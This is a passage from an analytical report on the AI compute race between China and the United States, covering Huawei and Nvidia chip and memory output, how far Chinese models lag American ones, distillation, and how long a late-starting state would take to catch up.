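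The amount of usable high-bandwidth memory (HBM) depends on how many wafers memory makers devote to it and what share of the output works. The same method gives the gap in memory bandwidth, which is how fast chips can read their memory.

| Nvidia's advantage | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Compute per gigabyte | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total compute | about 200 times | about 100 times |
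| Bandwidth per gigabyte | 0.96 times | 2.9 times |
| Total bandwidth | 71 times | 32 times |

In 2026 Huawei's main problem is a shortage of memory. By 2028 CXMT should be starting 100,000 wafers a month for HBM, up from 5,000 at the end of 2025, with better yields. But Nvidia will by then get much more computation from each gigabyte, so Huawei's total, though it rises to about a million H100-equivalents, will be only 1 percent of Nvidia's. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as Chinese companies supplied, for over $40 billion, it would reach only 11 percent.

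Year-end wafer counts overstate how fast production is growing. Epoch AI adjusts for the gradual rise in production during the year and for the five months between starting a memory wafer and finishing an accelerator. These adjustments cut its 2026 estimate for Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by a factor of four.

The figure for 2028 depends heavily on Rubin Ultra, a chip that Nvidia has not finished. Epoch AI assumes that it will have 256 gigabytes of memory, but reports have ranged from 192 gigabytes to a terabyte. With a terabyte on each chip, Nvidia could make only about a quarter as many from the same supply of HBM, and the 100-fold gap would shrink to about 25-fold. The memory shortage is pushing Nvidia towards less memory per chip, which is worse for Huawei because Nvidia could then make more chips.

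China compares better on memory bandwidth, where being several years behind is less of a disadvantage. Huawei would have about 3 percent of Nvidia's bandwidth in 2028. Bandwidth matters most when a model is generating its answer, because the chip has to read much of the model from memory again for every few characters. At the prices Epoch AI assumes, $20,000 for Huawei's 950DT and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300, the two chips offer about the same bandwidth per dollar, although Huawei's price increase may have changed that.

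### Why other assessments differ

McGuire reached similar percentages from different production figures. His main case had Huawei making 400,000 accelerators in 2025, a million in 2026 and two million in 2027. Even if Huawei made twice as many, which he considered very aggressive, he found that it would produce only 5 percent as much compute as Nvidia in 2025 and 2 percent as much in 2027. The aggressive case for 2025 now looks about right, since Epoch AI and Patel and colleagues both put production at around 800,000. McGuire had quoted SemiAnalysis as expecting only 200,000 to 300,000 that year, although Patel and colleagues had called a figure of 200,000 significantly wrong.

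McGuire thus underestimated how many chips Huawei could make, at least in his main case, but this hardly affected his conclusion. Nvidia's output and the power of its chips were growing so fast that doubling Huawei's numbers added only a few percentage points. McGuire uses the result to argue for keeping export controls. However, much of the 2025 production used TSMC's dies and Korean memory, which the controls had failed to stop.

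*Innovation under Pressure* argues, to the contrary, that the American strategy of controlling choke points has failed. It and McGuire disagree less about the facts than about how to judge China's progress. McGuire compares China's compute with Nvidia's, while the essay considers whether China can replace foreign machines and parts, and how fast. If China made every part of its accelerators by 2030 but still had only a tenth of Nvidia's output, it would be self-sufficient but far behind. Self-sufficiency matters more to a state that mainly fears being cut off, while relative output matters more to one that fears losing a race.

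Other optimists expect Huawei to make up for weak chips by linking more of them. The Straits Times quotes the Morgan Stanley analyst Charlie Chan as saying that the "effective gap is narrowing" through better packaging, networks and software. Huawei calls a group of tightly linked accelerators a supernode, and the version with the 910C has 384. In Huawei's own simulation, a cluster of 100,000 chips does 2.75 times as much useful work when it is built from large supernodes instead of eight-chip servers. A gain of that size over Nvidia's systems would cut this year's 25-fold gap to about ninefold, but much of the gain disappears in a fair comparison because Nvidia already links 72 chips in a rack. Huawei also hasn't published measurements of how fast distant chips in its largest systems can exchange data.

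The supernodes Huawei has sold are also spread across many customers. AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026) reported that Huawei had delivered more than 1,000 of them to over 370 customers. At 384 accelerators each, that is about 384,000 in total but only around 1,000 per customer on average, far fewer than a company needs to train a leading model.

Xu also said that Ascend had probably overtaken Nvidia in China, based on the sales Huawei can count. American controls and Chinese policy had both kept Nvidia out of much of the market, so this shows that Huawei has customers, but not that its chips are better. Xiang Ligang, the head of a Beijing research institute, told the state-run *Global Times* that the gap with the international frontier was "no longer wide" (Ma, 2026, *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles*). CEIAS puts China three to five years behind TSMC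 in making processors and three to four years behind the leaders in memory.

Company executives are more cautious about supply. SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, said in November that the industry expects a severe shortage of capacity until the middle or second half of 2028, and that computing chips may stay scarce after that. Xu expects world supply to catch up with demand in about 2029, and Chinese supply to do so somewhat later.

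After that, China's output could grow very quickly. In Epoch AI's optimistic case, Chinese companies start two million DRAM wafers a month by the end of 2030 and use 30 percent of them for HBM, 18 times as many as at the end of 2026. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That is 12 to 18 percent of what Nvidia should make in 2028, and Nvidia will presumably have grown further by 2030. It is also between half and four-fifths of what Nvidia is making in 2026, so even in this case Huawei would be more than four years behind in total output.

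## How has China kept its AI models competitive while short of chips?

Chinese developers have kept their best models roughly four to eight months behind the leading American ones by training mainly on American chips, using them efficiently and probably learning from rival models' answers. Chinese fabs will supply less than 5 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, but a developer needs only a small share of a country's chips to train one good model. It needs many more to run experiments and serve users, which is where the shortage hurts Chinese companies most.

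### How many months behind

Analysts usually measure a Chinese model's lag as the time since an American model first did as well. Epoch AI calculates it from an index that combines many tests. American models have led that index since 2023. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, runs its own tests and keeps some private so that developers can't train on the questions. DeepSeek estimated its own lag in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on the model it released in April.

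Two other Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and Moonshot's Kimi K3, drew attention in the summer. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers the first, and Zvi Mowshowitz discusses the second in a blog post, *On Kimi K3*. Most of China's best models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports Mozilla's estimate of how far these models lag.

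| Estimate by | Models | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese models since 2023 | 7 on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models since January 2026 | 4 on average |
| DeepSeek | V4-Pro, reasoning tests | 3 to 6 |
| CAISI | V4-Pro, tests in five fields | about 8 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, all fields | about 6 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, hacking tasks only | about 4 |
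| Mowshowitz | Kimi K3 | at least 4, probably 6 |
| Mozilla | Chinese open-weight models | 4 |

Estimates of the lag differ partly because of how analysts calculate it. scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that companies release models months apart, and a Chinese model's score usually falls between those of two American ones. Suppose the best American model scores 100 in January, its successor scores 110 in May, and a Chinese model scores 105 in July. The lag is six months measured against the January model and two months measured against the May model. Drawing a straight line between the two American scores gives a lag of four months.

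The choice of test matters more. On the tests that DeepSeek picked, CAISI found V4-Pro about level with American models two months older. On CAISI's own tests, the closest match was OpenAI's GPT-5, which was eight months older. V4-Pro scored 96 or 97 percent in competition mathematics, so a perfect model would score only 3 or 4 points higher. PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites a program in another language, can separate models more clearly. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent on it and V4-Pro scored 44 percent.

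CAISI combines its tests into one rating for each model, much like a chess rating, and the difference between two ratings gives the ratio of their odds of solving the same task:

odds ratio = 10^(difference ÷ 400)

GPT-5.5 had a rating of 1,260 and V4-Pro 800, so the American model's odds of solving a given task were about 14 times as high. If V4-Pro had an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would have about a 93 percent chance.

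Headlines often give the gap as a percentage of test scores instead, which makes it look tiny. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reported 2.7 percent in the spring. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cited Bloomberg Intelligence's figure of 6 percent for June. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state newspaper China Daily, put it at around 3 percent in October. Such figures can't be converted into months, because gaining a few points may be trivial on one test and take a year on another.

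The gap between Chinese and American models has closed on at least one measure. Kimi K3 tied with GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's ranking, in which people vote for the better of two models' answers, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). Arena's co-founder Ion Stoica said that Chinese models, once six to nine months behind, might now be only two or three months behind. In the same week, an anonymous Anthropic executive said Chinese competitors were six to twelve months behind his company. 观察者网's *“中国AI只差两三个月”，硅谷坐不住了* (2026), a Chinese account that draws on Bloomberg, reports both estimates. It also reports that leading Chinese AI figures said at an event in Beijing earlier in the year that China was still clearly behind. Their view deserves some weight, since they had little to gain by understating their own work.

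### American chips in Chinese data centres

China's chip output understates what its AI companies can use, because they also have chips bought abroad in earlier years. DeepSeek trained V3 and R1, the models that made it famous, on Nvidia H800s (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026, *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*). Nvidia could legally sell the H800 to China until October 2023, and chips bought before then still work. According to the South China Morning Post, the most advanced Chinese models still depended on American chips for training when DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026.

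Licensed purchases added less compute in 2026 than Erich Grunewald had forecast. He expected China to acquire compute equal to about 320,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips that year, with a 90 percent range of 150,000 to 600,000. About 60 percent would come from legally imported H200s and about 25 percent from Huawei's Ascends. The rest would come from smuggled chips and from Ascends with processors made illegally abroad.

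By Epoch AI's figures, a B300 has the computing power of about 3.4 H100s, so the forecast comes to 1.1 million H100-equivalents. H200s would provide about 650,000 of these, and since an H200 does arithmetic as fast as an H100, China would have had to buy about 650,000 H200s. At an assumed $27,000 each, they would have cost nearly $18 billion. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of such chips, or about 90,000 at that price, in the quarter that ended in late October, and it had stopped shipping them by mid-November. Four quarters of sales at that rate would have totaled less than $10 billion. Other ways of converting B300s lower the number of H200s the forecast implies, but not by enough to match Nvidia's sales.

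The forecast was too low for Huawei, however. A quarter of the total would be about 270,000 H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to make more than three times that. China's total for 2026 may therefore be close to the forecast, but with far more Chinese chips and fewer American ones.

Smuggling is harder to measure. In Grunewald's forecast, smuggled chips and foreign-made Ascends total about 160,000 H100-equivalents. Gordon (2026) reports in *DeepSeek unveils its newest model at rock-bottom prices* that American officials have long alleged that DeepSeek used smuggled chips, or accessed others through front companies in countries such as Malaysia.

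Renting chips may matter more than smuggling them, and it is mostly legal. Grunewald left rented chips out of his total because the Chinese companies that use them don't own them. According to SemiAnalysis, which he cited, ByteDance is the largest customer of the American company Oracle, and their biggest joint cluster, in South-East Asia, might reach 250,000 B300-equivalents by the summer of 2026. That would be about 850,000 H100-equivalents, nearly as much as Huawei's whole output for the year.

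Renting compute lets a company avoid the delays of building fabs and data centres, but it isn't internal balancing. Like an alliance, it can fail when it is needed most. ByteDance depends on a company from the United States, China's rival, and Congress could end the arrangement by restricting Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips.

### DeepSeek's training runs

DeepSeek shows how little compute a final training run needs. A common rule of thumb for the arithmetic in such a run is

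operations = 6 × active parameters × tokens

DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, which are pieces of text about three-quarters of a word long. For each token, the model used 37 billion parameters, the numbers it adjusts as it learns. Training therefore took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. DeepSeek reported that this required 2.8 million chip-hours on a cluster of 2,048 H800s. The widely quoted cost of $5.6 million is the rent for those hours at $2 each. It excludes the price of the cluster, salaries and all the earlier experiments.

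DeepSeek's V4-Pro uses 49 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 33 trillion tokens, so training it took about three times as much computation as training V3. At V3's efficiency, that would take 10,000 H800 chips about five weeks. A country that gets only a few percent of the world's new chips can still set aside that many.

| Model | Date | Training chips | Operations in main run |
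|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | December 2024 | H800 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| R1 | January 2025 | H800 | Further training of V3 |
| V4-Pro | April 2026 | Disputed, probably mostly American | 9.7 × 10^24 |
| V5 | 2027 (planned) | Ascend 950 | Unknown |

Several design choices keep these numbers low. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, divided into many specialised parts, and uses only about 3 percent of the parameters for each token. This saves arithmetic but not memory, because the whole model has to stay in memory. DeepSeek stores most of the parameters in four bits each, so V4-Pro takes up roughly 800 gigabytes, or the memory of six Ascend 950DT chips.

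A model also stores a working record of the text it has processed so far, which it uses to generate each new token. For a text of a million tokens, V4-Pro's record is a tenth the size of its predecessor's, and each new token takes 27 percent as much arithmetic. The memory saving is especially useful in China, where high-bandwidth memory is scarcer than processors.

The chip shortage seems to have encouraged research on efficiency. Jin and colleagues found that Chinese research shifted towards compression, cheaper fine-tuning and more efficient inference (running a finished model to answer users) after the export controls of 2022. But researchers might have moved in that direction anyway as models became more expensive to run.

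But efficiency closes the gap only if American companies don't adopt the same methods. DeepSeek publishes its methods, so those companies can use them on many more chips. DeepSeek's advantage in running costs is also smaller than the difference in list prices. It charged $3.48 for a million tokens of V4-Pro's output, while OpenAI charged $30 and Anthropic $25 for their leading models. When CAISI compared V4-Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of about the same ability, V4-Pro was cheaper on five of seven tests. Across all seven, it ranged from 53 percent cheaper to 41 percent more expensive.

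### From Nvidia to Ascend

The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train R1's successor on Huawei's Ascend chips, with encouragement from the Chinese authorities. It couldn't complete a successful training run, even with Huawei engineers there to help. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training, kept the Ascends for inference and missed its planned release date.

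Training demands more of the hardware than inference. During training, thousands of chips have to exchange results after every step, so one slow link delays them all and one failed chip can stop the run. Inference divides into small, independent jobs, and if one group of chips fails, another can serve its users. Ascend chips have run inference for DeepSeek's models on a large scale since early 2025, according to *国芯训练国模！DeepSeek下一代大模型计划用昇腾芯片训练* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 东方财富网.

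Sources disagree about whether DeepSeek trained V4 on Huawei's Ascend chips. Gordon wrote in April that DeepSeek said it had. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) cites a Chinese report from November that Ascends had mainly been used to run DeepSeek's models, and that DeepSeek would also use them to train V5. The later account is more convincing, because a plan to train V5 on Ascends would hardly have been news if DeepSeek had already trained V4 that way.

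*Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* (James, 2026) reported an intermediate step in June. The Shenzhen government claimed that a team led by Huawei had used 1,000 Ascend 910Cs for post-training, the stage in which developers refine a model that has already learned from a mass of text. Those chips are equivalent to about 760 H100s, so the test was much smaller than a full training run. *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) reported at the time that Chinese chipmakers were still struggling with training.

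V5 will be the real test of whether DeepSeek can train a leading model on Huawei chips. *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (Li, 2026) suggests that this will happen in 2027. The supply of chips alone shouldn't prevent it. An Ascend 950 has about half the arithmetic speed of an Nvidia H800, so 20,000 of them could complete a training run as large as V4-Pro's in about five weeks if they worked as efficiently as DeepSeek's Nvidia chips did. Huawei will make about a million 950s in 2026. If V5 is late or DeepSeek quietly trains it on Nvidia chips, the likely cause is that Ascends don't yet work reliably together in such large numbers.

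### Learning from rivals' answers

In distillation, a developer sends a strong model a large number of questions and tasks, then trains its own model to produce similar answers. This saves compute that the developer's model would otherwise use to find good answers to hard problems. If that model solves a programming task once in a hundred tries, it needs about a hundred attempts to produce one success it can learn from. A stronger model may supply a working solution on its first attempt.

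At $25 to $30 per million tokens, buying a hundred billion tokens of answers would cost $2.5 million to $3 million, about half as much as DeepSeek V3's final training run. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to train competing models on these answers, and both have accused Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of doing so. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, Donald Trump's science adviser, alleged "industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American technology. China's foreign ministry called the allegation groundless.

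Distillation is also an ordinary technique that companies use on their own models. To make V4, DeepSeek trained separate models to specialise in mathematics, coding and other fields, then taught a single model to imitate all of them. A Chinese company that distils well is therefore not necessarily distilling American models.

Mowshowitz considers Kimi K3 "somewhat distilled" and thinks it does better on tests than in practical use. He also judges it closer to the frontier in post-training than in pre-training, the first and usually largest stage, in which a model learns from trillions of tokens of text. Training heavily on a rival's answers would produce this pattern, since those answers help most with post-training. But a shortage of chips would also hold back pre-training, so the pattern doesn't show how much Moonshot copied.

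### What the shortage still costs

When DeepSeek released V4-Pro, it said a shortage of high-end compute limited how much traffic it could serve. It expected the model's price to fall substantially once Huawei shipped its Ascend 950 supernodes in the second half of the year, according to *The Week the Race Happened*, a newsletter post on Chinese AI.

Some of those chips have arrived. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) describes two hours of traffic on Ascend 950s, during which each user received about 138 tokens a second, much faster than anyone reads. The median wait for the first token was 277 milliseconds. These results are good, but they are for V4.1 Flash, from DeepSeek's smaller and cheaper line of models. Most of the input was also text that the system had already processed and stored, which shortens the wait.

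AI companies use the same chips to serve users and to do research. Suppose a Chinese company has the equivalent of 30,000 H100s and needs half of them for its customers. If it trains a model of V4-Pro's size on 10,000 chips for five weeks, its researchers have only 5,000 left for other work. A rival with ten times as many chips and the same number of customers could do that run and still have 275,000 for experiments. The rival could test many ideas at full size, while the Chinese company would have to test them on small models and hope that they still worked on a large one.

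This probably slows releases too. DeepSeek released V4 sixteen months after V3, with only smaller updates to V3 in between, and its failed attempt to train on Huawei's Ascend chips accounts for part of the wait. Bloomberg Intelligence found that American companies use plentiful Nvidia chips to maximize performance, while Chinese companies use computing power more sparingly and may give up some performance.

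### What would happen if American companies withheld their best models?

Chinese developers need access to a model's answers to copy them. In *The Great AI Game*, an analysis for the Austrian Institute for International Affairs, Späth (2026) compares the way open-weight models follow the frontier to a rubber band, because each advance pulls them along within months. He expects the future of this pattern to depend on whether leading companies can protect their models from cheaper replication.

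In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected organisations, which partly tested whether withholding a model holds back Chinese developers. In CAISI's July assessment, Mythos Preview scored 80 percent on PortBench and GLM-5.2 scored 42. But GPT-5.5, which was on public sale, scored 78, so Chinese developers could still learn from a model almost as good at this work. On a test of building attacks on a web browser's software, Mythos Preview scored 57 percent, GPT-5.5 41 and GLM-5.2 21. Withholding a model therefore keeps little from a company's followers unless the model is well ahead of those its competitors sell.

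American companies try to stop their public models from helping with cyberattacks, so if Chinese developers relied heavily on copying those models, their own should be especially weak at hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 never gained full control of its target in 41 tasks, while the best American models did so in 20 on average. The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain the gap. But CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was less far behind in hacking (about four months) than overall (about six months). GLM-5.2 also struggles with hard tasks on PortBench that no safeguard blocks, so the weakness in hacking may have little to do with what Chinese developers could copy.

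The effect of delaying American releases depends on how much of China's progress comes from copying. If all of it does, a six-month delay before each release would increase China's lag from 4–8 months to 10–14 months. Copying probably accounts for only part of the progress, so the increase would be smaller. DeepSeek designed its own memory-saving methods, and Chinese companies have strong researchers, published papers and their own older models to build on. Even before a release, they would learn something from hearing that a rival had succeeded.

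Unlike a delay, a permanent ban on outside use would make the lag grow every year, at a rate that depended on how fast Chinese companies could progress with their own ideas and chips. Scarce compute would hurt them more, because they would have to work out solutions that they can now buy for a few dollars. However, every leading American company would have to take part, and each would lose the sales that pay for its data centres. The customers they turned away could switch to Chinese open-weight models.

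## Can a state that starts building now catch a rival whose AI improves within months?

If a rival keeps expanding its chip output at today's pace, a state that starts building fabs now can't match it until well into the 2030s, if ever. The state's AI models don't have to fall as far behind, because one good training run needs only a small fraction of the number of chips the leader has. The delay in chips matters most if AI becomes powerful enough within the next few years to decide a conflict. In a rivalry that lasts decades, the delay matters less than when the leader's growth slows.

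### What has to wait for what

A government can start work on power, people and fabs at the same time. But it has to obtain the machines, complete the fab, raise its yield, produce the chips and build the cluster in that order, and this sequence usually determines how long the whole effort takes.

A state that signed up TSMC in December 2026 could expect volume production in mid-2031 if the project moved at the pace of the company's first Arizona fab. Turning the processors into finished accelerators and installing them would take some months more, so a large cluster could start up around the beginning of 2032. A data centre takes 15 to 20 months from cleared land to its first running building, so the state gains nothing by starting one before about 2030 unless it can import chips in the meantime.

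Electricity supply can determine when the whole project finishes. In a region where a grid connection takes seven years, a request made in December 2026 would bring electricity at the end of 2033, almost two years after the chips were ready. In that case, gas turbines could let the whole project finish sooner. Staffing determines the finish date only if the state can't hire experienced engineers abroad, because someone who leaves school in 2027 will not be leading work on an advanced process until at least 2037.

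China starts one step earlier, by developing its own chipmaking machines, which will probably not be good enough for 7 nm chips until the early or mid-2030s.

### How far the rival gets in the meantime

Suppose a rival's output of computing power grows by a factor g every year and the build takes L years. By the time the new fab opens, the rival's output has grown by

growth during the build = g^L

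Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's annual chip output will rise from 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to nearly 100 million in 2028. At that rate, about 2.1 times a year, output would grow about 19-fold in four years. A state that set out in 2026 to match Nvidia's output that year, and took four years to do so, would then be making about 5 percent as much as Nvidia. The table, which is an illustration and not a forecast, adds a slower rate for comparison.

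| Build time | Example | Growth if the rival doubles every two years | Growth at 2.1 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | Another TSMC fab in Taiwan | 2 times | 4 times |
| 4 years | First fab by a foreign company, at best | 4 times | 19 times |
| 5 years | A new company such as Rapidus, at best | 6 times | about 40 times |
| 9 years | Chinese immersion machines in large-scale use at 7 nm | 23 times | over 700 times |

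At the faster rate, cutting one year from the critical path helps about as much as doubling the size of the project. A government in a hurry should therefore be willing to pay a lot for experienced builders and quick permits.

The formula assumes that the state makes nothing until the build is finished. China already makes chips, so for China it is more useful to compare growth rates. If the follower's output grows by a factor h each year, the time until it draws level is

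years to parity = ln(gap) ÷ ln(h ÷ g)

By Epoch AI's figures, Nvidia's lead over what Huawei could make with only Chinese high-bandwidth memory shrinks from about 200-fold in 2026 to 100-fold in 2028. If the gap kept halving every two years, Huawei would catch up in about 2041.

### Why these rates can't last

If Nvidia's annual output grew 2.1 times a year for ten years, it would exceed 35 billion H100-equivalents. Colossus 2 needs about 0.8 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. Even if chips became ten times as efficient, running that one year's output would take more electricity than China and the United States together generate today. The growth rate Huawei needs is even less sustainable. To halve the gap every two years while Nvidia grows 2.1 times a year, Huawei would have to nearly triple its output every year until 2041.

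The 2041 date is therefore not a forecast, and parity could come earlier or later. In Epoch AI's optimistic case for Chinese memory, Huawei goes from about one million H100-equivalents in 2028 to between 12 and 18 million in 2030. If Nvidia kept growing at its previous rate, it would lead Huawei by a factor of 24 to 36 in 2030 instead of 50, and if both continued at those rates, they would reach parity between 2034 and 2037. But Epoch AI notes that pairing more computation with each gigabyte of memory takes more processor silicon, so the limit could soon move from memory to SMIC's wafer output, which depends on lithography.

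Nvidia's growth is more secure in the short run, because its memory suppliers plan to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on new fabs by 2030. After that, its growth depends on whether power companies can supply enough electricity and whether customers keep paying.

### AI improves faster than chip output

Chip output doubles in about a year, while some measures of what AI can do double several times in that period. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, that models' time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes in half of its attempts. Public models now reach up to 27 hours. If that pace held, time horizons would double about 13 times in four years,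 to more than a century of one person's full-time work.

Nobody could test a model on such a task, and the trend may well end long before then. But even if progress slowed a great deal, AI could still improve faster than a state could build a fab. With only one doubling a year, the 27 hours would become almost eleven weeks of work by the end of 2030.

A time horizon also doesn't measure how much of a real job AI can do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks are self-contained and clearly specified, so a two-hour task is one that a new employee with no background knowledge could finish in two hours. Someone who knows the project might need much less. Models improve unevenly. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds the clearest acceleration in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. In one of METR's tests,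 its staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such extrapolations with data on work inside OpenAI and Google. For tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time, Naam finds that horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is only about five doublings, or a year and a half at METR's rate. If the gap stayed at that size, real work would reach the extrapolated horizons that much later, still long before a new fab could open. Naam's more serious point is that the gap is growing. Between June and October, the horizon for OpenAI's real work grew much more slowly than the extrapolations predicted.

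China's chip industry is years behind America's, but its best models are four to eight months behind, or roughly one to two doublings. So a four-year build doesn't put a country's models 13 doublings behind.

### Do better algorithms make chips less important?

On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that better algorithms had contributed more than anything else to recent growth in what models can do. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, said the same day that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. He is quoted in a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

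China could manage a training run of that size. An H100 is rated at 989 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. At 40 percent of that rate, about 32,000 H100s could complete 10^26 operations in three months. Those H100s would have less than 4 percent of the computing power of the accelerators Huawei should make in 2026, though Huawei's chips have not yet been shown to train models reliably in such numbers. Training DeepSeek's V4-Pro took about a tenth as many operations as a run of this size would.

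This is good evidence that a state can train one of the best models without having the most chips. It is weaker evidence that other developers can do the same, because Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than they do. They would also have to learn how Anthropic does it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated how much AI was speeding up the company's research, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative because it wanted to withhold "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

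Finding better algorithms takes chips as well, and Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

A company with equally good researchers but a tenth of its rival's compute would progress at about 35 percent of the rival's speed. If AI systems did all the research, a chip shortage would also reduce the labour, because those systems run on chips. A company with a tenth of the compute and a tenth of the labour would progress at a tenth of the speed. The exponents are rough estimates, and a follower can copy ideas instead of discovering them, so the formula probably overstates how much China loses.

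Some algorithms also work better in larger training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example in which splitting a model into specialised parts makes a tiny training run 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10^25 operations four times as efficient. A small country that can only afford small runs would gain little from such a method. China would gain most of the benefit, since V4-Pro's training run already used about 10^25 operations.

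Kaplan's evidence therefore weakens the link between fabs and the quality of a country's best model more than the link between fabs and how fast that model can improve. It also provides little information about how many copies of the model a country can run. An army, a health service or a team of automated researchers may need millions of copies working at once, and each copy needs chips.

### If decisive AI arrives within a few years

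The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that in 2027 an AI will be so good at AI research that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than stop using it. The forecast is based partly on METR's estimate that Anthropic is now making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

If they are right and such a system gives its owner a lasting advantage, any fab that a state begins now would open too late to affect the outcome. Even TSMC's next fab in Taiwan won't produce chips until 2028. The contest would depend on chips that already exist or are in production. A state that was behind could still buy or rent chips, steal a model or negotiate, but it would not have time for internal balancing.

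I would not plan on 2027 alone, and neither should a government.

In August, the most confident of these forecasters gave such a system only an even chance of arriving before 2029. A forecast that changes this much in three months could reverse. The estimate behind the forecast is also uncertain. METR reports that much of the evidence has several plausible interpretations.

Even a large lead in AI may not be decisive against a nuclear power. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) collects several views on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most valuable tasks at least as well as people. In it, James Fearon argues that AGI would not let a country reliably destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear weapons in a first strike, or stop every missile sent in return. The attacker could not rehearse the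 strike realistically, and the defender could use decoys or move its weapons unpredictably. If Fearon is right, China could lose the race to AGI and still be safe from invasion. A country without nuclear weapons or a nuclear-armed ally would lack this protection.

### If the rivalry lasts for decades

A follower that starts four years late and then grows exactly as fast as the leader stays four years behind, even in a contest as long as the Cold War. If both grow by a factor of 2.1 a year, the leader also stays about 19 times larger. The gap closes only if the leader slows down or the follower speeds up.

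A slowdown in the leader's growth would help the follower a great deal. If the leader's output grew by only 20 percent a year, a four-year delay would leave the follower with about half the leader's output instead of a nineteenth. China could gain if an electricity shortage slowed American companies first.

The leader's older chips would not keep it ahead for long, either. When output grows by a factor of 2.1 each year, the latest year's chips provide slightly more than half of all the computing power the company has ever sold. A follower that matched the leader's output for two years would therefore have more than three-quarters of the leader's total, even if it had made nothing before.

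Optimism about a long contest is therefore reasonable for a large country that can survive being behind, but less so for one that might have to make lasting concessions in the meantime, such as giving up territory or accepting a rival's control of its computing infrastructure.

### If AI speeds up building itself

AI could shorten the critical path. If it can speed up a share p of the work by a factor s, the new build time is

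new time = L × (1 − p + p ÷ s)

Suppose a Chinese EUV machine would take another 12 years, half of it spent on design, software and analysis and half on physical work. If AI made the first half ten times as fast, the machine would still take 6.6 years, and it would take six even if AI made that half instantaneous.

Going below six years means speeding up that work as well. AI Futures Project suggests that automated laboratories could run more experiments and advanced robots could speed up machine production, but it considers the size of these effects a large source of uncertainty. Its lithography forecast is based on ASML's history, so it can't simply be combined with the group's forecast of superhuman AI researchers in 2027. If those researchers arrive on time, China may develop EUV lithography earlier than the late 2030s.

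The way AI models are trained is a reason to expect slower progress in factories than in software. Developers let a model try a task many times and reward success, which works well when a computer can check the result in seconds. Newsroom America notes that this is harder when success takes a long time to confirm. Fabs are a clear example because trials there take months.

Using AI to build faster would not necessarily help the follower catch up, because the leader can use AI in its factories too. If AI cut a four-year build to two years but also let the leader grow as much in one year as it used to in two, the leader would still grow 19-fold during the build. The follower gains only if AI speeds up the follower's work more than the leader's. This could happen, since copying a known machine may be easier to automate than inventing the next one, but the leader will usually get better AI first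 and have more chips to run it on.

### Could the delay tempt a rival to strike first?

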